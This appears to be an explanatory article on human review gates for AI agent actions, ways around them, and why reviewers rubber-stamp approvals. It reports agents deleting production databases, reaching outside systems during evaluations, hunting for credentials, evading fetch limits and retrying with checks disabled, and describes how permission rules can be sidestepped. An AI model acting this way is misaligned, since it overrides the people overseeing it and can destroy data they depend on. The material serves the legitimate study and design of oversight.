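# Human oversight channels for AI actions and the ways around them

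## What oversight channels and bypass paths are

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking steps, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. Most agents now in use run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the program plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. The model does the planning. The software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into commands and returns the results. In oversight, an action is a step that changes something outside the agent's own text, such as running a command, sending a message or altering a database.

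The model itself only produces text, so it proposes an action before the action happens, and software can hold the action and ask for permission. The point where the action waits is the gate. The oversight channel is the whole route from the proposed action through review and decision to execution and a record. A bypass path is any route by which the action can happen without passing the gate meant for it. A company with a careful reviewer and a good log can still lose its data through a route that involves neither.

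### The five stages of a channel

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's customer database. The agent proposes deleting the records of 40,000 customers who have bought nothing for seven years. Company rules require a data manager to approve every deletion.

At the proposal stage, the model has written a database command but the harness has not run it. A reviewer can judge the proposal much more easily if it shows the command and the number of rows it will erase than if it says only "Remove stale records", though both may have the same effect.

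In the review that comes next, the data manager will want to know whether any of these customers have unpaid invoices, whether a backup exists, and whether anyone asked for the clean-up. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows the user a short description and the exact command, then asks whether to proceed. The reviewer can also be a model. In Claude Code's "auto mode", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

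The decision may be to allow the proposal, refuse it or change it, for instance by exempting every customer with an invoice on file. Often no person takes part. In the scheme that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes, deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules then approve low-risk ones, and whatever remains goes to a human. The sorting depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. In auto mode, a refusal goes back to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user.

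The action executed has to be the one the reviewer approved. If the manager approves "delete everyone inactive for seven years" and the job runs a month later, the same command will match a different set of people. Reid and colleagues recommend a fresh check of authority at every privileged action, especially after delays, retries and handoffs between agents.

The last step is to record what happened. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes nearly the same sequence, a "review episode" that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. In the database example, the log must also include the action's effect, because the manager's "yes" alone doesn't show whether 40,000 records disappeared or 60,000.

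### Review before, during and after the action

The channel just described puts review before execution, but a company can place review elsewhere. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) finds three arrangements in common use: approval before each consequential action, inspection of results afterwards, and triggers that require review only when the agent meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation.

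Only review beforehand can reliably prevent an irreversible action. If an agent asks after it has acted, "the interaction is notification rather than control," according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). Prior approval also has weaknesses, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes two. First, an agent may violate a rule before it reaches the approval step. For example, the database agent might copy the customer list to an outside service to look for duplicates before asking to delete anything. Second, steps that each look harmless may add up to something nobody would have approved, such as 500 deletions a day for eighty days.

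Review during the action means watching it and stopping it if necessary. This works for a deletion that runs in batches over an hour, but it would have done little for PocketOS, a rental-management software company. A coding agent deleted the company's production database (the live one that customers depend on) and backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the broader point that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may fail against agents that act very fast or irreversibly. A stop also has to reach every program involved, because sub-agents, which an agent launches to do parts of a task, can keep running after that agent has ended.

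Some systems that seem to review an action while it happens actually review it beforehand. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors test runs in real time for attempts to escape the test environment. When it flags a step, it blocks that step from running, ends the task and alerts a human. The review therefore happens during the task but before the flagged action.

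Reviewing an action afterwards cannot prevent the first harm, but it can limit the harm if the action can be undone. A company can make deletions reversible by having the agent only mark records as deleted and waiting thirty days to purge them permanently, which gives a reviewer time to catch a mistake before the data is lost. Claude Code's auto mode takes a similar approach to edits to files inside a project. These edits run without the classifier because version control, which keeps earlier states of files, lets people review them later.

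Later review can also find actions that no gate stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search through test transcripts found, after the fact, three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

### What counts as a bypass

A bypass path can exist for years without anyone using it. Suppose a settings file that the agent can read contains the password for the database's administrator account. The bypass path exists from the day someone saved that file. If the agent later logs in with the password and deletes the old records, the deletion is an off-path action, meaning an action actually taken through a bypass path.

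Several other things resemble a bypass and call for different handling.

| Term | In the database example | How it differs from a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping | The manager clicks "approve" without opening the list | The deletion passes the gate, but nobody applies judgement |
| Override | A warning mentions unpaid invoices; the manager has the authority to proceed and does | The deletion passes the gate, and the rules permit the decision |
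| Emergency access, or "break-glass" | Private data is leaking from a record; an engineer removes it at once through a special account that logs every step | The company provided this route for cases where waiting would do harm |
| Exemption | A standing rule lets the agent delete test records unasked | The company chose in advance to let these actions skip the gate |
| Gap in coverage | The agent also changes customers' credit limits, and nobody ever considered whether that needs approval | The company never meant a gate for the action |

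The distinction between a gap in coverage and a bypass path is the hardest to draw, because it depends on what the people who set the rule intended. Suppose the agent leaves every old record in place but overwrites all its fields with blanks. The gate's software checks for delete commands and finds none. The company clearly meant its rule to cover this, so the overwriting is a bypass, even though the software worked as programmed.

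A user of Claude Code can forbid "git push", the command that uploads code to a shared repository, but the rule will not match the same command with an extra option in the middle. Anthropic warns in its documentation that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program." If the user meant to block all uploads, as seems likely, the variant command is a bypass path. A company that never writes down which actions need review will find it hard to tell which unexpected actions were bypasses.

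The PocketOS incident involved both a gap in coverage and a bypass path. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, whose account Techzine relays, the agent ran into a credentials problem while working in a staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. It then used an access token that was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions on Railway, the company's cloud platform. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Crane said Railway's setup allowed the deletion without confirmation. Railway says it has since restored the data. If nobody at Railway meant to require confirmation for that kind of request, its absence was a gap in coverage. The token was a bypass path because its broad permissions let the agent exceed the token's intended limit.

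### Where bypasses come from

Sometimes a person avoids review. For example, a colleague of the data manager might run the agent's deletion by hand in the database console because the approval queue is long. A developer might also start Claude Code in the mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines where the agent can do no damage. An organisation can disable that mode in settings that its staff cannot override. Using the mode is an exemption if the organisation permits it on a sealed test machine, but a bypass if the developer finds a way to run it after the organisation has forbidden it.

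In other cases the agent works around a refusal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. An agent can do this without a hostile motive. In one entry in the company's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. Anthropic classifies this as overeagerness, in which the agent goes further than the user would approve while trying to finish the job.

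The third source is a configuration that never sends the action to review. Many Claude Code users grant blanket permission for general-purpose tools such as the Python interpreter, to save clicking. Some of the commands that could do the most harm would then run without automated review. Auto mode therefore drops a list of known blanket permissions, though Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete. This kind of bypass can happen without anyone trying to evade review, and the agent may have no sign that review was intended.

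A bypass can have more than one source. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives, and that the agent, when questioned, admitted to violating explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent disregarded an instruction, and the configuration did not hold the command for approval. Anthropic's documentation for its own product makes the same distinction between instructions, which shape what the model tries to do, and permission rules in the surrounding software, which determine what it can do.

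### Five hard cases

When a user clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that covers later sessions in the same code repository. Permission to modify files lasts only until the session ends. Whether such an exemption is a bypass path depends on whether the user has the authority to create it. A developer working alone can exempt whatever they like, but a data manager who exempts deletions when company policy requires approval of each one has opened a bypass path, even though the software offered the option. Exemptions can also be too broad. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything it would allow, but people who write rules by hand can allow much more than they realise.

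An agent's deployment fails a safety check, and it tries again with the checks switched off. This is the least contested of the five cases. Anthropic lists the same episode among the actions its classifier should block, and the agent is clearly the source. If an engineer with the right authority used the same switch, that would be an override. Any disagreement is about whether "just get it deployed" gave consent to skip the checks. The classifier also has trouble judging consent. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, and in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. If the classifier does block the retry, the agent has attempted a bypass but taken no off-path action.

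A sub-agent may receive wider permissions than its parent. For example, the database agent may only propose deletions, but it launches a helper under a maintenance account that can carry them out. Reid and colleagues hold that a sub-agent should generally receive a subset of its parent's permissions, narrowed at each handoff. An ordinary gate can miss the problem because the helper receives its parent's instruction in place of a user's request, so the instruction looks fully authorised. For this reason, auto mode checks the task when the parent delegates it. The extra permission is a bypass path if it lets the helper delete without the manager's approval. If the helper's deletions still go to the manager, the permission is too wide but the gate still works. People can reasonably disagree about the source of the problem. It may be a configuration error if the wide permission was a careless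 default, but a parent that launches the helper because the manager has just refused is working around the refusal.

Suppose the deletion job has frozen the database and customers cannot log in. At three in the morning, an engineer kills the job, restores the records from a backup, and files the request afterwards. If an emergency procedure allows this and requires paperwork the next day, it is emergency access. Without such a procedure, it is an off-path action whose source is a person, and a late approval does not change that, since no reviewer could have stopped it. "Bypass" describes the route an action took, not whether the engineer deserves thanks or a reprimand, though many engineers will resist the label when the fix was right.

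The most contested case is a reviewer approving a script without seeing what it runs. Suppose a manager approves a prompt that reads "run cleanup script", and the script deletes 40,000 records. If the manager could have opened the script but didn't, this is rubber-stamping. If the screen offered no way to see inside, whether the action was reviewed depends on what counts as the action. Someone who defines the action as running the script will say it was reviewed. Anthropic tells its classifier to judge a command by its real effect rather than its surface text, so when an agent writes commands into a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to assess the contents. By that standard, which fits the definition of an action as a change in the outside world, the deletion was never reviewed, even though the manager approved the script.

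## Why reviewers approve without examining

A manager who approves a cleanup script without opening it leaves an ordinary log entry, which makes rubber-stamping harder to spot than a bypass. Laziness explains less of this behavior than one might think. Psychologists documented its causes in radiologists, baggage screeners and computer users long before anyone had to approve an AI agent's commands.

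### Habit and deference

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests tends to assume the forty-first is harmless before reading it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on designing approvals for AI agents, cites two earlier findings. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept a consent dialog without examining it if it looks like familiar boilerplate, and Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few users pay attention to or understand the permission screens that appear when they install software. With AI agents, a reviewer may also need information that the action itself doesn't contain. For example, a command that deletes 40,000 customer records doesn't show whether a backup exists.

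Another weakness is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People corrected the errors less often when a correction took extra effort, and also when they already thought well of AI. Rejecting an action takes extra effort at most approval gates too, because the reviewer has to work out what the agent should do instead, whereas approving takes one keystroke.

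Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even trained reviewers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

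People don't always defer to machines, though. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point and from the general public did an identification task with AI advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. So automation bias can't explain every careless approval, and the reviewer's role may matter as much as their trust in the machine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person who oversees an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished. It also revives Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation that the more the machine does, the less practised the person who must step in when it fails. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, but the conflict between using an agent and overseeing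 it is easy to see in any coding session.

### Missing what seldom appears

Even reviewers who are trying to catch problems miss a larger share of them when problems are rare. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe explains that someone asked to look for lions in a city park will glance around and ignore a tawny shape that would alarm them on the Serengeti. In one of his laboratory experiments, volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the threats when there were 20 among 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 among 1,000.

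Laboratory volunteers face few consequences for a miss, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) repeated the test on working radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. The images carried invented names, and nobody reported recognising one as a plant. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 images in one sitting, knowing it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six missed 12% of the same cancers in the study sitting. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Evans and colleagues admit that the two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, but one would expect people to try harder with apparently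 real patients.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgements, helps show what goes wrong. It takes the share of real targets a person reports (hits, H) and the share of empty cases they wrongly report (false alarms, F), and converts each to a position z on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how much evidence they want before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's criterion rises sharply when targets are rare, by 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable effect on sensitivity. People can still see the target, but they are readier to answer that nothing is there.

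The mammogram figures fit this only in part. The criterion rose from about −0.28 in the sitting to 0.16 in the clinic, a clear shift towards "nothing there". But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 against 1.8, perhaps because busy radiologists looked less closely. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. They also found signs that journals favour large effects, so the true shift may be smaller than their average.

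Their main result was that the shift grew when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. An agent's user arguably gets a crude version of the same feedback, since each approved command that runs without incident confirms that approving it was fine.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. If this account is right, a break would help a tired reviewer more than a reminder that dangerous commands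 exist.

Dangerous agent commands are probably far rarer than one in ten, and people miss a larger share of items that are extremely rare. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

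This is still only an analogy for reviewing agents' commands, because a developer can read every character of a dangerous command without understanding what it does, while anyone who looks straight at a T will recognise it. Evidence about how people review agents' commands has to come from people doing that task.

### Anthropic's test with a dangerous command

The largest such test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. They approved or refused an agent's requests in an environment built for the test. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command would not have run even if approved.

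Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The two overlapped heavily:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, at least, a person checking after the automated reviewer would have caught six more of the 1,053 commands. Another 110 got past both. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that people click through prompts but stresses that the automated reviewer would have let 11% of the commands through.

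The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation and mind wandering would both predict this decline. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

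The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic published it to justify making auto mode the default in its own product, and Anthropic chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, such as their code or their employer's database. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or convinced them that a strange command was a harmless part of the exercise. It is also a little unclear who they were, since they are "professional testers" in the article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. Finally, Anthropic gives no false positive rate from the experiment for either side, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless.

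Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work rather than an artificial setting. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

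A smaller experiment the same month gives reason not to generalize from the 13.6% figure. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

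The participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in everyday language, the session took about eleven minutes, and the actions they ought to refuse were common. However, the overreach was milder than a destructive command, and some of the approvals may have been sensible. While 88.2% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, only 20.6% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

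A second group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance and so saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because which actions reached the second group depended on their own rules, but the result doesn't support the idea that people who see fewer prompts will automatically read them better.

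### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic says that so high a rate suggests many users click by reflex, though the rate alone may not show that they approve without reading.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers approve without examining. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which two are dangerous and 28 are merely unwanted. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random without reading any also approves 97%, but will usually let both dangerous requests through. The approval rate depends almost entirely on the harmless requests, and Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

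The argument still needs a premise about how people respond to dangerous requests, and only a test with known answers can supply it. The swapped prompts in Anthropic's study are such a test. Testers who had already seen 50 prompts refused a clearly dangerous command about 5% of the time, while Claude Code's real users refuse 3% of all commands. The two groups are different people, but if the figures carry over at all, a reviewer late in a session barely distinguishes a dangerous command from an ordinary one. The 97% approval rate then does look like a symptom of inattention, though it doesn't explain why reviewers are inattentive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust when it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

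Airports routinely run seeded tests. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener at once if they have found it. Officials use the results to decide who needs more training. The fakes may also help people detect real targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed fewer real targets when 50 extra ones were scattered through 250 ordinary displays. When people had two kinds of target to look for, however, the benefit went mainly to the kind that appeared more often among the extras. A company that seeded its approval queue only with mass deletions would therefore have little reason to expect reviewers to catch more leaked passwords.

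Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but the same users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they haven't stopped paying attention to the agent altogether. This difference is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because someone may reject a harmless plan for building the wrong feature, and bad plans are surely more common than dangerous commands.

The information shown to the reviewer probably matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and side-by-side comparisons of file changes ("diffs") give an approver the most information, and that the most common prompt, a raw single-line command, gives the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt had shown the user a command without its effects.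 One example is "python3 setup.py". As with the manager's "run cleanup script", a reviewer can't tell what it will do by reading it more closely.

Developers' own accounts support this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve, without close review, four of the seven types of action in the survey, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

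Knowing the danger did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly, but the gap persisted after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone also reported more unexamined approvals than others, for six of the seven action types. These are self-reports, so frank developers may look worse than they are. Even so, the finding agrees with Wolfe's remark about screening that you can't fix the problem by telling yourself the task is important.

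### Reviewers of AI-written code over seven months

Hasty approval within one session might wear off by the next day, so Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied whether scrutiny declines over months. They used reviews from GitHub, a site where many programmers share code. Someone who wants to change a project there submits a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The sample included 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

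Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of people's reviews, comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yet the median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

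To check whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' requests and 37.8% of the humans'. By June the humans' rate had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the agents', so the growing leniency applied to agents in particular. The agents' requests had not become shorter, which rules out one way the work might have become easier.

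Yu and colleagues consider three explanations and favour the third. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code deserved more trust. They may have approved code because they had more work than they could handle. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely.

They treat the fall in comments as evidence against justified trust, arguing that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would still inspect their code as deeply. That seems too strict, because someone with good evidence that a colleague's work is sound will reasonably check it less, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. They also show that reviewers who became more approving commented less, but an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so the two measures will move together to some extent anyway.

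Timing is a better argument for habituation. The number of agent reviews a person had already done predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. If the explanation were that agents improved during the year, the date should have mattered more. But a team may also learn with practice which jobs to give an agent, in which case its reviewers would see better code as they gained experience.

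The evidence for overwork is even weaker. The longer waits suggest a backlog, but they include the time a request sat unopened, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading. Reviews that took longer were not significantly more likely to end in approval.

The study doesn't measure whether the code was good. All four agents it compares received updates during 2025, and if their work improved enough, reviewers were right to approve more often. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this. Planting known faults in some of the pull requests would have settled much of the question, as the dangerous prompts did in Anthropic's experiment, but it is hard to see how anyone could do that ethically in other people's live projects.

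### Anthropic's backlog of training environments

In one case at Anthropic, specialists reviewed training material that mattered to their own employer, rather than an agent's requests to take individual actions. The material consisted of environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when a scoring program judges that it has succeeded. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

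Anthropic had automated the search for such flaws, but a person still had to judge each environment the software flagged. By spring 2026, according to Anthropic, it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each had to be repaired and recertified before it could be used in another training run.

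Anthropic had other reasons for the freeze besides the backlog. It had discovered that some training runs had accidentally used the model's private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this might teach a model to hide its thoughts. It also wanted to clean up code that had become messy.

Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say when this happened, so it may have been before the freeze, after it, or both.

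These reviewers disbelieved the monitor, whereas automation bias would have led them to believe it. They resemble the people in the West Point comparison who rejected good advice. Like the user who clicks "yes" to a dangerous command, they chose the answer that let work continue. Reviewers who see many false alarms will also come to expect another one, much as users do after a long run of harmless prompts, although Anthropic gives no figure for how often its monitors were wrong. It says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who build the environments to make the flags more precise.

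## Why people leave the review path under workload

People under pressure sometimes bypass review entirely, so the reviewer never receives a request. They run the command themselves, borrow an account that doesn't need approval, or turn off the approval prompts. Waiting for review takes time and effort now, while the harm it might prevent is unlikely and may fall on somebody else. A deadline makes the wait harder to accept, and a long run of harmless actions makes the danger look small.

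People in computer security have long disagreed about whether users who bypass safeguards are being foolish. Schneier (2009), in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*, reproduced the abstract of a paper that called ignoring security advice "entirely rational from an economic perspective", because the effort of following the advice outweighs the harm it prevents. One of the paper's examples is browser warnings about website certificates, practically all of which it found to be false alarms. The argument concerns ordinary computer users and applies less well to an AI agent with access to a live database, since one bad deletion could do more harm than years of waiting for approvals. But people judge danger largely from their own experience, and a developer has probably never seen the approval step prevent anything.

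### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees explained their choices by the drawbacks and benefits they had experienced or expected. The researchers proposed that organisations treat employees' willingness to comply like a financial budget. People follow the rules up to a threshold and then comply less, so an organisation should use that willingness where compliance matters most.

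*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the idea, adds that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden someone could measure, and that it accumulates over separate tasks. On this account, an approval queue draws on the same budget as the passwords, encryption and software updates an employee has already dealt with that day. Someone may skip a four-minute approval in the afternoon that they would have accepted in the morning.

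Seventeen interviews can show how people reason, but they can't establish where the threshold lies or how much it varies. The idea is also easy to apply after the fact, because one can always say that a skipped control exceeded the budget. A fairer test is whether people skip controls that hinder them more often than those that don't. Evidence from hospitals and factories bears on that question.

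### Shadow security

People who leave the official route often replace it with something of their own. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) gave the name "shadow security" to the alternatives that employees devise, unseen by their security department, when they care about security but think they can't comply with the policy. The study analysed 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each with staff of one multinational company in Britain and the United States.

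All 118 people understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described active steps to protect it, so lack of concern was not the problem. But 47 said the prescribed way of working slowed them down, 53 said security measures had blocked their work, and 43 had resorted to unofficial methods, such as asking a sender to change a file's extension to get it through the filter. Another 38 mentioned devising their own solutions because technical support or access set-up was too slow. Thirteen mentioned people using colleagues' accounts. One described a newcomer who received access about four months after joining, shortly before he was due to leave, and had used other people's logins until then.

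One employee who had no encrypted memory stick copied files to an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. The deletion, which is the "security" in shadow security, was meant to reduce the risk, but the employee may not have known that deleted files can often be recovered. A developer does much the same when they ask a teammate to glance at an agent's command and then run it outside the approval system. The command gets some review, but the review leaves no record, and the teammate may not know what to look for.

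Kirlappos and colleagues describe line managers, whose own performance also depended on getting work done, as complicit in the arrangement. Nearly half of the employees said their teams took up security messages through discussion with a manager or colleagues, yet the three managers in the sample had received no security training. Eight employees said that nothing seemed to happen when they reported problems, which gave them little reason to keep reporting.

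The figures count people who mentioned something and are not measured rates. The interviewers asked about policies in general and didn't press for confessions, which probably lowers the figures. But the participants volunteered through a company newsletter, and people with a grievance about security may have been more likely to volunteer.

### Barcodes on the doorjamb

Barcode medication systems in hospitals are a closer parallel to an approval gate. A nurse scans the medicine and then the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alert if they don't match the order. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports on a study of five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, joined a formal analysis of possible failures,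 and read a month of logs from four of the hospitals.

In a study of barcode scanning for hospital medicines, researchers found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, in supply rooms and on their own belt rings, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Some carried several patients' already scanned medicines on one cart. Many of the causes were mundane, such as computer carts too bulky for the room, dead batteries, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, and barcodes covered by labels reminding staff to scan them.

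According to the logs, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of 307,698 medication administrations and 4.2% of patient identifications. The software allowed these overrides and asked for a reason. Neither percentage includes the most worrying workaround, scanning a copy of the patient's barcode on the doorjamb, because it looks like a normal scan in the logs. Koppel and colleagues warn that the override figures don't show how common workarounds are.

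The study supports the compliance budget in part. Koppel and colleagues linked slow or difficult scanning procedures to 14 of the 15 workarounds. In the logs, however, nurses gave slowness or difficulty as the reason for only 35 medication overrides, and a barcode that wouldn't scan as the reason for 24,620. The equipment may have been that bad, or "wouldn't scan" may have been the easiest reason to enter. If the equipment was at fault, the compliance budget is the wrong explanation for much of this behaviour, because a nurse with an unreadable barcode can't follow the rule even if willing to.

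Even so, over a later twelve-month period at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts, nearly four for every thousand scans, apparently led nurses to switch to a different medicine or patient. A nurse who avoids the scan gives up that protection, though the chance that it would have mattered on any single round is small.

### Defeated guards in factories

Many industrial machines have a guard with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Workers defeat interlocks, for example by inserting a spare key into the switch so that the machine runs with the guard open. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a 2020–2022 survey by the German social accident insurance system of 839 people, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and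 permanently on 10%.

How much a safeguard hinders the work seems to matter a great deal here. When asked which tasks most often led to defeated safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and 52.1% named setting up the machine, both of which require a close view of the moving parts. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, while only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which DGUV says workers generally find less of a hindrance. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a British study of computer-controlled machine tools, also associated defeating with particular jobs, including setting the machine and clearing away metal shavings.

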